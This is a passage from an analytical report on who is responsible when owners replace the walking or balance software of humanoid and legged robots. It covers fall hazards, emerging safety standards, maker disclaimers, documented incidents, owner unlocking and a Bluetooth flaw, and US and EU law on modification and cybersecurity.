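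The robot can also injure someone after the impact by resting on them. It weighs 343 newtons, so half of its weight would put about 170 newtons on a trapped hand, which is above the factory limit of 140. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. They describe the appropriate contact limits for humanoids as completely unknown, because the existing figures are for a single arm on a stable base.

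Keeping people away would solve the problem, but few living rooms have enough space. The separation distance formula for industrial arms can be applied here by using the one-second fall as the stopping time and the robot's height as the stopping distance. With the same reaction time and margins as before, even a robot standing still needs 1.6 × (0.1 + 1.0) + 1.2 + 0.2 = 3.16 m of clear space on every side, compared with 1.09 m for the slower of the two arms in the earlier example. A robot that hands people things also has to come within reach of them.

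A better stop uses the motors to lower the robot before switching them off. If the 35 kg robot first squats so that its centre of mass is 0.3 m lower, the fall releases only 103 J. Prather and Keller's report gives example levels of emergency-stop behaviour that a future standard could use. The last column applies them to a robot whose owner has replaced the balance controller.

| Level | What the robot does on a stop, fault or power loss | After the owner replaces the balance controller |
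|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything at once | Still works, and the robot falls |
| 1 | Uses brakes to take energy out of the motion | Works if the brakes do not depend on the replaced software, but the robot may topple |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | Lost, unless a separate controller does it |
| 3 | Observes its surroundings and moves to a safe state, in one variant on reserve power | Lost, unless a separate controller has its own access to the sensors |
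| 4 | Moves at all times so that a sudden collapse would endanger nobody | Depends on every movement the new policy makes |

Without a second controller, only the two crudest levels can still hold after the control software is replaced. According to the same report, software can change this kind of behaviour entirely, so a level would apply only to a robot running particular software. A maker could truthfully advertise level 3, and the owner could reduce the robot to level 0 in an afternoon by changing its software.

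Prather and Keller also conclude that balancing is part of the robot's safety system. An owner who installs a new walking policy has therefore replaced a safety function, probably without realizing it. The performance levels used for industrial arms are a poor way to judge the replacement, because they are based on component failures, and a robot can fall on a wet floor with every component working. Prather and Keller suggest measuring how often a behaviour succeeds under stated conditions, as the car industry has begun to do for automated driving. No standard test for this existed when they wrote, and they made each robot's manufacturer solely responsible for proving safety, which it can't do for a controller it has never seen.

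An independent safety layer for a balancing robot would have to do more than the safety monitors on a robot arm. It would need its own balance controller, on hardware that the owner's software cannot overwrite, and enough stored energy to lower the robot after a power failure. It would also have to take over while the robot could still recover. Unitree's G1 runs no such layer in debugging mode.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concentrated on physical safety, with recent work on collision avoidance, compliant mechanisms and controllers that cope with hardware failures and falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standardisation or social and ethical questions. The review also found that the adaptation of key safety standards in this research lagged behind the technology. An engineer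 can find many published methods for making a humanoid fall more gently, but much less on how to show that a robot meets an agreed requirement, a problem that arises every time someone replaces the robot's policy.

### The standards now being written

ISO has begun writing a standard specifically for robots that need active control to stay upright. Part 1 of ISO 25785, described in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. Work started in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a component supplier that sits in the working group. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft, two stages behind the revision of ISO 13482. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

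Part 1 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It covers intended use and misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but its published scope does not mention software installed by the user. A separate Part 2 will cover the integration of these robots into applications. This would restore the integrator's role for industrial humanoids, and a warehouse that loads its own walking policy would look to Part 2 for its duties. Part 1 also excludes any robot whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid steered by remote control could therefore come under the standard only when a policy takes over.

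For household robots, the scope of ISO 25785-1 refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. Prather and Keller find little help there. The 2014 edition tells makers to minimise tipping and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs, which do not cover machines that balance themselves or take steps. The revision has clauses on stability control and on instability during travel and collisions, but its list of changes since 2014 does not mention robots that balance actively. Balancing robots in people's homes, which have the least supervision, therefore fall under a standard that was not designed for them.

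Prather and Keller's report does not fill the gap and was not meant to. Prather explains in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that the study group spent 18 months on it and produced a roadmap for later standards. The report proposes that the standards body ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. Its chapters on classification and stability discuss learned policies, including ones that keep learning during operation, but not owners who replace them. If ASTM published a standard fall test, a policy author could run it on a borrowed robot and publish the result, which would give owners better evidence than a demonstration video.

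In North America, UL 3300 already covers some robots that deal with the public. UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025) includes commercial service robots that run without a trained person stepping in. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*, the robots must be safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and the standard accounts for people at greater risk because of age, disability or difficulty reading warnings. It excludes purely industrial robots, robots that move patients, and anything the manufacturer identifies as a toy intended only for children.

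UL 3300 comes closest to addressing setup by someone other than the maker. A note in its scope allows an instructed person to start or configure the robot, for instance in a school, without this counting as intervention during operation. The note clearly covers a teacher who chooses a lesson from a menu, but it is doubtful that it covers one who loads a new motion policy. The scope does not mention replacement control software.

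China is producing the largest number of standards. Its first standards system for humanoids, published in 2026, covers six areas, including safety and ethics. More than 120 research institutes, companies and users took part, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the industry ministry proposed in August to produce that many by 2028. The proposal includes common interfaces and a unique identifier for each robot. An identifier would help an investigator trace a robot to its maker, but would not by itself show whose control policy was running at the time of an accident.

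The first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general rules, perception, planning, motion control, task operation and simulation testing, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Unitree helped to draft the perception standard, which is voluntary and meant to make robots easier to compare. None of these public descriptions mentions policies that owners install. If China regulates these policies, it will most likely do so in the application standards, which govern operation and maintenance as well as development (CGTN, 2026).

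## Legged robots and humanoids sold with joint-level access

The standards for household robots do not clearly make anyone responsible for assessing a walking policy that the owner installs. Makers partly fill this gap in their manuals, warranties and terms of sale, where they state what they will and will not take responsibility for. These documents also show how makers that invite customers to replace the control software try to divide the risk.

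### Who gets to program the robot

Unitree limits programming access to certain versions of its robots. According to MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree G1 User Manual*, the G1 EDU supports user programming, which Unitree calls "secondary development", but the standard G1 does not. The base version of the EDU responds only to a remote control, so a buyer who wants to write software needs at least the next version up. The EDU's knee motors can produce 120 N·m, compared with 90 N·m in the standard model, so the customers who may replace the balance controller also get the robot that can hit harder. In September 2026 Unitree added an upgraded model, the G1+, according to TechNode's *Unitree launches upgraded G1+ humanoid robot with six major upgrades* (2026).

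The Go2 robot dog also comes in consumer versions. In its 2023 manual for the AIR and PRO models, Unitree calls the Go2 "consumer-grade" and asks users not to make "dangerous modifications". Attaching a blade to a leg surely counts as one, but it is less clear whether programming a new gait does. MYBOTSHOP repeats the request in its own Go2 manual, which also explains how to command the joints directly.

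Buyers of Spot, a four-legged robot, can get the joint-level licence in Boston Dynamics' *RL Researcher Kit* for reinforcement learning, which also includes a simulated model of the robot and a repair service. The kit does not include developer support, according to Boston Dynamics' *Reinforcement Learning Research Kit*. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes* introduced the joint-level interface as "experimental". Rainbow Robotics' *Level 0 Developer Guide* presents learned walking policies as a typical use of its joint-level interface and warns that direct control can make falls and collisions more likely.

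### What the makers disclaim

The narrowest clauses concern repairs to the robot. In the 2021 manual for the Go1, the Go2's predecessor, Unitree excludes from its warranty damage that occurs when users run their own programs in developer mode without a protective frame and rope. The examples cover both the high-level interface, such as a user's vision system steering the robot into a sharp object or off a drop, and the low-level interface, such as a motor hitting its joint limit or vibrating at high speed. A user who had the frame and rope could therefore argue that the warranty still applies.

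AgiBot sets no such condition for its A2 humanoid. Its *Risk Warning and Safety Precautions for Motion Control Development* calls the use of custom learned policies "an experimental operation" and excludes hardware damage caused by debugging or loss of control. AgiBot warns that the robot may fall or make severe abnormal movements even if the developer follows every step it recommends. It says the severity depends on the policy's stability, its settings and how well it copes with new situations.

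AgiBot sets tighter limits for another humanoid, the X2. Its *Boundaries & Disclaimer for Secondary Development* forbids customers to run their programs on the computer that controls the robot's motion, and asks them to add plug-ins rather than replace official components. It also forbids them to start many programs at once while the robot is standing or walking, and recommends starting no more than two a second. The burst of new connections can delay the motion controller and make the robot fall, even if the customer's programs never send a joint command.

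Unitree's general disclaimer for its robot dogs has users promise to be responsible for their own actions and "all consequences arising therefrom". Unitree prohibits unauthorised modification and accepts no responsibility for the resulting damage. Loading a control policy through the interface that Unitree sells for this purpose is presumably authorised, while altering motor firmware probably isn't. But Unitree reserves the final right to interpret the disclaimer and the right to change it without notice.

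Some of the wording is imprecise. If misoperation injures a child, an elderly person or anyone else on a list of vulnerable people, Unitree "will not bear all the losses". Read literally, this means Unitree would bear some of the losses, although it probably meant that it would bear none. The injury lawsuits discussed later depend on whether courts enforce such clauses.

The safety distances are inconsistent too. The Go2 manual tells users to keep the robot at least two metres from crowds, but the general disclaimer rules out crowded places only where people are less than a metre apart. For Unitree's humanoids, the reseller Legit's *Disclaimer and Safety Instructions* recommends a distance of at least one metre. The G1 is 1.27 m tall, so if it topples stiffly towards someone a metre away, it will hit them. The safety distance estimated in the previous section for a slightly shorter robot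 was more than three metres.

### What still works in low-level mode

MYBOTSHOP warns Go2 buyers that low-level control "bypasses the built-in balancing safeguards entirely". Some other protections remain, but they differ between robots and several work only if the user sets them up.

| Protection | Status in low-level mode |
|---|---|
| Limits on joint angle and torque | Spot keeps commands within its physical limits. The Go1 warranty leaves the user to pay if a motor hits its joint limit |
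| Response to a crashed program | Spot's commands expire. The G1's joints hold the last command |
| Joint-speed limit | Optional on Spot, and the user must include it in every command |
| Remote damping command | Available on the G1 and Go2, but the user should test it with their own program |
| Balance and obstacle avoidance | The user's software must provide them |
| Suspension frame, clear area, simulation tests | Left to the user |

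The damping command makes the joints resist movement without holding a pose. According to MYBOTSHOP, it makes the G1 "slowly fall to the ground". That is gentler than going limp, but a 35 kg robot still lands on whatever is beneath it. The instructions are for a robot running Unitree's own software. In debugging mode, the user's program may keep sending commands, so a developer should test on a suspended robot whether the button overrides them.

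Other emergency stops also need preparation. AgiBot tells A2 developers to check that the emergency-stop button is switched on and fully charged, so a flat battery in the button could disable the stop. Users of the sample programs in Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control* have to start a software emergency stop separately.

Spot's fast data stream reports joint positions and speeds 333 times a second but leaves out faults and battery charge. Boston Dynamics suggests requesting fault and battery data separately at a lower rate. If a control policy reads only the fast stream, the robot could keep walking after it has reported a fault.

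### From simulation to hardware

A typical deployment of a learned walking policy has seven steps, and each includes a check that can miss something.

1. The developer trains the policy in simulation. Students at Carnegie Mellon University did this for the G1's legs, according to Carnegie Mellon's *System Implementation*, and controlled its arms separately. Good results in simulation mean little if the simulated robot differs from the real one, for instance because someone has since bolted a camera or an arm to it. Boston Dynamics supplies the masses and motor behaviour of a standard Spot, but the developer must account for any additions.

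2. The developer runs the policy in a second simulator, as AgiBot recommends. A policy that has learned to exploit a quirk in one simulator's physics will often fall over in another. But if both simulators use the same incorrect description of the robot, the policy can pass in both and fail on the hardware.

3. The developer connects the policy to the robot. In RoboVerse's *Unitree RL*, a script reads a configuration file that identifies the policy. The example file is for a G1 with 29 joints, but G1s have between 23 and 43. With the wrong file, a command intended for one joint could reach another. RoboVerse tells users to configure their own safety interlocks.

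4. The developer hangs the robot from a frame and stops the built-in software. Unitree begins its G1 debugging instructions by securing the robot to a bracket and locking the bracket's four wheels. The developer then uses a button combination to enter debugging mode. If the robot doesn't respond as in the teaching video, Unitree advises pressing a second combination several times. A developer who misreads the robot's response may leave two programs competing for the joints.

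5. The developer sends a small command to one part of the robot. MYBOTSHOP's test for a suspended Go2 moves the rear left leg with 1 N·m, about 2% of the robot's peak torque. This confirms that commands reach that leg. It doesn't test the other three legs or the policy's ability to balance.

6. The developer lowers the robot until its feet touch the floor, and only then starts the policy. MYBOTSHOP gives this order for starting the G1's own software, and a learned policy may depend on it even more. A policy trained on the ground expects the floor to push back. In the air its corrections don't have the expected effect, so it may make larger and larger ones.

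7. The developer slackens the rope and lets the robot walk in a clear area. This is the first real test of balance, and it covers only that floor and that load. Boston Dynamics warns that Spot's estimates of its own position and speed may be less accurate when it slides or rests on its knees. A policy that relies on them gets worse information just when it most needs to recover.

The frame in step 4 protects the robot from falls, but it also creates the danger in step 6. If a developer hangs the robot as advised and starts a balance policy too early, the policy will be running in a situation its training probably didn't cover. The frame also needs to be strong enough to hold a thrashing robot.

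Nobody outside the developer's team has to approve these steps. The results can also go out of date without the developer changing anything. According to *Unitree G1*, a firmware update appears to have removed one walking mode from a version of the robot, leaving only one that the guide calls broken. A high-level program tested before that update would run on different walking software afterwards. If someone then got hurt, Unitree would find it harder to attribute "all consequences" to the user.

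### Boston Dynamics' terms for Spot

Boston Dynamics deals with joint-level access more directly. The December 2025 version of its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) requires buyers of the licence to acknowledge that their programming may make the robot behave in unexpected ways that do not match its documentation. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) contain the same acknowledgement.

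The sale terms also set out who covers claims by injured outsiders. Suppose a university's own control policy makes a Spot run into a visitor, who sues Boston Dynamics. The company promises to cover its customers against injury claims only where defects in the robot's materials or workmanship were the sole cause, and a faulty policy written by the university is not such a defect. The university has promised to cover Boston Dynamics for injuries caused by its use of the robot where the university is responsible for the claim, except to the extent that Boston Dynamics was negligent or broke the law.

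Boston Dynamics caps its total liability to the customer at the greater of the robot's price and the customer's payments over the previous twelve months, but the customer's promise to indemnify Boston Dynamics has no such cap. Both sides agree not to claim indirect losses from each other, with exceptions for prohibited uses and breaches of the software licence.

It is less clear whether the warranty covers joint-level control. The warranty excludes falls caused by the robot's surroundings, and customers lose it if they operate Spot outside the specifications in its user guide. Yet the joint-level licence exists so that researchers can make Spot do things its documentation doesn't describe. The researcher kit is advertised with hardware servicing, which suggests that Boston Dynamics expects to repair robots after failed experiments, but a careful customer would want that confirmed in writing.

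Boston Dynamics also prohibits unstructured use of Spot in homes and any use as a weapon, and may disable the robot if a customer does either. Customers must promise to use appropriate safeguards. In the EU and UK, buyers of the Spot Arm also agree to carry out a conformity assessment for their intended applications (see the section on the Machinery Regulation).

### The pledge against weapons

Makers have accepted wider responsibility for one kind of misuse. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other organisations published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They warned that weapons on widely available robots raise "new risks of harm and serious ethical issues" (Fortune, 2022). They promised not to weaponise their robots or the software they develop, and added that "we will not support others to do so" (Michigan Tech, *Leading robotics firms say general purpose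 robots should not be weaponized*, 2022). One signatory was Open Robotics, known for its open-source robot software. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) describes the letter as the result of a year's discussion about how the organisation's technology could harm society.

The pledge does not stop a customer from writing targeting software for a robot it already owns. Boston Dynamics backs the pledge with its power to disable the robot. Unitree's disclaimer relies on a promise from the user, and its wording is narrower. It rules out weapons of mass destruction and military purposes that "jeopardize national security and interests", but not every armed robot.

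Still, the signatories accepted that selling a robot gives them some responsibility for what customers do with it. But most of these companies' documents suggest that the seller is not responsible when a customer's control policy accidentally injures someone.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Most publicly documented incidents with these robots became known through viral videos, and nearly all involve Unitree machines. Unitree may appear so often simply because it has sold many robots and people often film them.

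Unitree has publicly blamed a buyer's software in one case. In December 2025, a G1 that was copying its operator's movements kicked him, and he collapsed in pain. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*, Unitree responded that the buyer had developed the combat routine and that it had supplied only the hardware. The blogger who posted the video blamed a delay in the copying, which better technology might cut to 0.1 seconds. But even without a delay, a robot that copies a kick can hit anyone in front of it.

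Unitree's answer also leaves out the balance controller, the software that keeps a robot from falling over when it kicks. If the buyer's program used a high-level interface, Unitree supplied that controller as well as the hardware. It is unknown which interface the program used.

In July 2025 an H1, a larger Unitree humanoid, thrashed violently while hanging from a crane. It belonged to a team that develops remotely piloted fighting robots. A team member later explained that they had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground", according to VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), an AI-generated incident summary, reports that the crane collapsed and narrowly missed technicians. The team chose to run the policy, but it is unknown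 who trained it.

Two months earlier, another robot believed to be an H1 had thrashed on a test frame in a Chinese factory. The engineers switched it off before it injured anyone, according to heise online's *Malfunction*. New Atlas had heard a technical explanation but could not get Unitree to confirm it. It is not known whose software was running on that robot, or on an H1 that lunged at a festival visitor in Tianjin in February 2025 after the visitor offered to shake hands. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes the lunge to a programming or sensor error but does not identify the programmer.

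At a public show in Urumqi on 1 June 2026, a robot in a clown wig, probably a G1, spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. He fell but was not seriously injured, according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). The AI Incident Database lists Unitree as the alleged developer and the amusement park at the city's botanical garden as an alleged deployer. Nobody has established who wrote the kicking routine or whether a person was controlling the robot.

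In August 2026, an H1 in Beijing sprinted, veered off course and crashed (Mullick, 2026, *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*). Other humanoids hit barriers, thrashed or broke at the waist during preparations for robotics events in the city (OECD, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events*). The recorded harm was property damage. It is unknown whose software was controlling these robots.

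A month later, a Unitree humanoid kicked an engineer in a research laboratory in Zhejiang. Filankembo (2026), in *Un robot devient fou et se déchaîne (encore) sur un humain*, describes a barrage of kicks and punches, but Libero 24x7's *Robot umanoide Unitree fuori controllo, calci volanti sfiorano l'ingegnere* says the kick only grazed him. The robot began to move after the engineer started a program whose author is unknown.

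In October, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at the company's partner summit. The software was presumably Unitree's, but the company had not commented when Global Times published *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

In most of these cases, an injured person would not know whether to blame the robot's maker, whoever wrote the control policy or the person who ran it. A tamper-resistant record of which program was sending joint commands would often settle this. Boston Dynamics tells customers that Spot may capture performance and application data, but this data would help only if it identified the policy.

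### Fair warning or a way to shed risk

The disclaimers can be read as fair warning to experts. The makers tell developers what can go wrong and advise them to use a frame, clear the area and test in simulation. They cannot test a policy that a customer has not yet written. Many buyers are laboratories and companies that want to write their own policies and can judge the danger, and an H1 costs about US$90,000, according to New Atlas. If makers had to pay for every failed experiment, they might withdraw joint-level access, and researchers would lose the easiest way to study walking.

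A less generous reading is that makers profit from an open robot while leaving its risks to everyone else. Customers' software helps to sell Unitree's robots, yet the company's general disclaimer covers more than that software and also makes users bear the risk of parts failing from normal wear. Only the maker can build an independent safety layer for a balancing robot.

The two readings fit different clauses. The Go1 and AgiBot exclusions are reasonable terms for an expert because they concern damage to the robot itself, which developers knowingly put at risk and can partly protect with a frame. Boston Dynamics' terms strongly favour the company, but they name the hazard and keep the company liable for its own negligence. Unitree's promise about "all consequences" is much harder to defend because it covers parts and firmware that the user can neither inspect nor change.

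Whether a warning is fair also depends on who receives it. The advice about the frame and simulation tests is useful to someone who trains policies, but an owner who installs a motion from Unitree's app store may lack the skills and equipment to follow it, and the boy in Urumqi received no warning.

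## Consumer robots unlocked by their owners

A laboratory that buys joint-level access accepts the maker's conditions, and the manual's instructions include hanging the robot from a frame. Some owners of cheaper robots got this access without asking the maker. In June 2023, the electronics site Hackaday reported that a programmer had written a replacement development kit for Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Unitree's own kit worked only with the expensive EDU version, but the replacement let owners of the basic models send high-level and low-level commands. A reader later commented that hobbyists had done the same for the consumer versions of the Go2.

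In December 2025, security researchers Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao enabled movements that Unitree's firmware had blocked on consumer humanoids such as the G1 AIR, according to the Chaos Computer Club's *Schedule* for its annual congress. The Go1 project had opened an interface that Unitree already sold to other customers, whereas the G1 researchers removed restrictions on what the robot itself would do. That could matter more for safety, depending on why Unitree had imposed the restrictions.

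### Locks that protect people and locks that protect a price

A maker's willingness to remove a lock for money is one clue to the lock's purpose. Unitree let anyone who bought the EDU version of the Go1 command its joints, so the lock on the basic models mainly protected the EDU version's price. Safety explains the restriction on the G1 even less well, because Unitree lets customers program only the EDU version, which has the stronger knee motors.

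A high price might still keep out some people who would get hurt. A university that buys the EDU version is more likely than a teenager to own a frame and have someone who reads the manual. But a wealthy beginner can also buy the EDU version, and a skilled student may be able to afford only the basic one. A maker that wanted to sell only to competent users could require training, or at least a signed acknowledgement of the risks like the one Boston Dynamics asks for.

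The purpose of the lock affects how much blame an owner deserves for breaking it. Suppose a maker caps its robots' walking speed, an owner removes the cap, and the robot then runs into a visitor. The owner has disabled a protection that the maker's risk assessment relied on, and the maker can fairly say that the robot it sold would not have moved that fast.

Suppose another owner unlocks joint commands on a basic model and loads a walking policy that any EDU customer could have run, and the robot falls on a visitor. This owner is at least as responsible as an EDU customer would be for running an untested policy near people, but avoiding the higher price did not make the fall any worse. The maker would struggle to argue that joint commands are too dangerous for the public, because it sells them. It could still point out that the owner never received the warnings that come with the EDU version.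 The section on injury lawsuits covers how a court would divide the compensation.

Unitree's lock on joint-level access protects its pricing, but it also keeps beginners out of a dangerous mode, because joint-level access switches off the balance controller. The lock is a poor safeguard now that hobbyists have publicly broken it. Since 2023, Unitree has had good reason to expect that some owners of basic models will send joint commands to their robots, which makes this reasonably foreseeable misuse.

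### Robot vacuums

Owners have also installed their own software on robot vacuums for years, often to stop the machine from sending maps of their homes to the maker's servers. This software commonly replaces the maker's app and cloud service but leaves the maker's navigation and motor control software running. Owners of robot vacuums and robot dogs may both call their changes jailbreaking, although they are changing different layers of the robot's software.

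The machines also differ greatly in kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s has 0.18 J, and a 15 kg robot dog running at 3 m/s has 67.5 J. The 35 kg humanoid in the earlier example released 206 J when it fell, more than a thousand times the vacuum's energy. If the vacuum's new software crashes, the owner can switch it off and it stays where it is.

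A robot vacuum moves slowly, but it can still fall down stairs or catch fire. It could fall if the new software ignores the sensors that detect an edge. Over a 2.5-metre staircase, a 4 kg machine releases about 98 J, although it loses much of this on the way down. The battery is the larger hazard. A 75 watt-hour battery stores 270,000 J, and a charging fault can release some of that as fire. An owner who replaces the firmware that controls charging therefore takes a greater risk than one who rewrites the cleaning route, even if both bypassed the same lock.

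### The Bluetooth vulnerability of 2025

Owners often unlock a device through a security weakness that strangers can also use. On 20 September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth feature that connects Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw gave an attacker within radio range complete control of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. An infected robot could automatically find and infect others nearby.

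Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May. They said the company stopped replying in July, so they made the flaw public. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2 and, according to Makris, had ignored an attempt to warn them.

The researchers at the December congress also found a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them remotely take over any G1 connected to the internet.

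These flaws make it harder to tell whose software was running when a robot hurt someone, since it could have been a stranger's rather than the maker's or the owner's. Without a reliable record, an owner could falsely blame a hacker, and a maker could falsely blame the owner. If a stranger took over an unmodified robot through a flaw the maker knew about, the maker's failure to fix it would matter far more than anything in the manual about secondary development.

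Unlocking can make a robot either more or less secure. A security update may close the hole that gave the owner access, so an owner who wants to keep access has to refuse the update and leave the hole open to everyone else. On the other hand, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." He had found Unitree robots sending data to servers in China without disclosure, and he advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth. A maker could avoid much of this conflict by offering an official unlocking method that requires the owner to be physically present, and then fixing every other way in.

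### What US copyright law permits

In the United States, an owner who breaks a software lock may violate copyright law even without copying anything. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which include computer programs. The Librarian of Congress adopts exemptions every three years. The current ones are in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), which took effect on 28 October 2024.

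The law firm Finnegan lists the devices that owners may jailbreak to add or remove software: smartphones, tablets, smart TVs, voice assistants and routers. The list does not include robots. A separate exemption for devices designed primarily for consumers covers only diagnosis, maintenance and repair. According to IP Update's *US Copyright Office Expands Rights to Repair Software-Enabled Devices*, the proposed exemption included "modification", but the final rule did not.

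An owner may therefore break a lock to get a broken robot dog working again, but probably cannot rely on the repair exemption to give a working one a new gait. In a borderline case, an owner who unlocked a G1 to restore the walking mode that a firmware update appears to have removed could reasonably call it a repair. It is less certain that the exemption covers a G1 at all, because many of its buyers are universities.

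The exemptions also do little for people who cannot write their own tools. Under the 2018 rule, owners could have someone else do a permitted repair, but marketing the unlocking tools remained illegal, even for repair (law.co.il, 2018). The exemptions still cover unlocking but not the sale of tools for it. Anyone who shares such a tool for robots therefore faces a legal risk that its users may not face.

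The current exemptions run until October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office began its next review in June 2026 and set a 24 August deadline for petitions, including those for new exemptions. It issued its proposed rule on 28 October. Any exemptions it renews will last until October 2030.

An exemption determines only whether breaking the lock violates Section 1201. The unlocked robot may still be dangerous, and the owner may still have voided the warranty.

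### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) puts the main duty on the makers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Makers must protect these products against unauthorised access, and the products' programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user".

The requirement concerns changes the user has not authorised, so a robot that its owner can unlock but a stranger cannot should comply. A maker can also comply by locking out everyone, including the owner, and may cite the Act as its reason. Where applicable, the Act also requires that users can reset a product to its original state and that the product records access and modifications, although users may turn the recording off. The buyer of a second-hand robot could use the reset to remove the previous owner's control policy. After an accident, the record could show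 whether someone had changed the software.

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but makers have had to report some security problems since 11 September 2026. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days of a fix. The duty applies only if a malicious actor has used the flaw without the owner's permission, so an owner who unlocks a robot does not trigger it. The researchers' disclosure to Unitree would not have triggered it by itself either. From December 2027, makers must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and have a policy for handling researchers' reports. Months of silence would be hard to reconcile with either duty.

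Under Article 22, which applies from the same date, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then makes it available on the market counts as its manufacturer and takes on the maker's duties. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the purpose for which the maker assessed the product. Making a product available means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Article 21 has a similar rule for importers and distributors.

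Article 22 therefore doesn't cover someone who unlocks a robot and keeps it, but it probably covers a business that buys basic robot dogs, unlocks them and resells them. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, such a business takes on duties only for the part it modified if the change doesn't affect the security of the whole product, and the original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest. Disabling the check on who may send commands does affect the security of the whole robot, so a business that unlocks robots this way takes on duties for the whole robot.

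Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, the duties of someone who shares only software depend largely on whether they charge for it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises non-binding guidance that the European Commission adopted on 27 July 2026. Under this guidance, an individual who publishes free open-source software is generally outside the Act, even if they include a donation link. Someone who charges for the software becomes its manufacturer. Code counts as open source only if it is available to the public, not just to paying customers. A hobbyist could therefore publish a free walking policy that thousands of people install on their own robots, and neither the hobbyist nor the users would have a manufacturer's duties under the Act.

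The Act deals with cybersecurity, so it would not cover the most obvious danger of that policy anyway. That danger is physical injury, which even a secure robot can cause, for example by falling on a child. The Act leaves such risks to other EU laws, including the Machinery Regulation and, where no more specific law applies, the general rules for consumer products.

### How general product safety law treats owners

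Those general rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024. Under Article 13, a person who substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part affected, or for the whole product if the change affects its safety as a whole. A physical or digital change is substantial only if it affects safety and meets all of these conditions:

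- The original risk assessment did not foresee the way the change alters the product.
- The change creates a new hazard, alters the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.
- Consumers did not make the change themselves, or have it made on their behalf, for their own use.

Under the last condition, a hobbyist who loads a new walking policy onto a robot at home does not become a manufacturer, however dangerous the policy is, and neither does a friend who installs it for them. Under the first condition, if a maker's risk assessment covers a change, the maker cannot later use this test to pass its duties to whoever makes that change. This gives makers a reason to leave replacement policies out of their assessments, although they must still consider foreseeable use when they design the product.

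According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), the person who makes a substantial modification should have to show that it does not affect the product as a whole. A business that changes a robot's voice could probably show this, but one that replaces the balance controller could not.

Most robots, however, fall outside Article 13 because it does not apply to products with specific requirements under EU harmonisation laws, which set common rules for particular types of product. A consumer robot dog is normally a machine, so the Machinery Regulation's test for modifications applies instead (see the next section). The exception for personal use in the general rules may therefore not protect an owner who modifies a robot.

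Software supplied separately from the robot may be treated differently. The European Commission counts apps and other software as products under the general rules. Unless machinery law already covers the software, a company that sells a boxing routine to consumers might therefore have to ensure that the routine is safe, even if the company never handles a robot. The table compares the likely results under the two laws.

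| What someone does | Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | General product safety rules, where Article 13 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Modifies their own robot | No manufacturer's duties | No manufacturer's duties |
| Modifies a friend's robot at the friend's request | Probably none, because nobody supplies the robot commercially | None, if it is for the friend's own use |
| Publishes free open-source control software as an individual | Generally none | Probably none without commercial activity |
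| Sells control software to consumers | Duties for the software | Duties for the software |
| Sells modified robots as a business | Duties if the modification is substantial | Duties if the modification is substantial |

A person without a manufacturer's duties can still be at fault. An owner who runs an untested control policy in a crowded street may be liable for carelessness, regardless of Article 13's provisions on personal use. The rules for altered drones address this more directly by giving duties to the operator.

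### The right to modify and the safety reply

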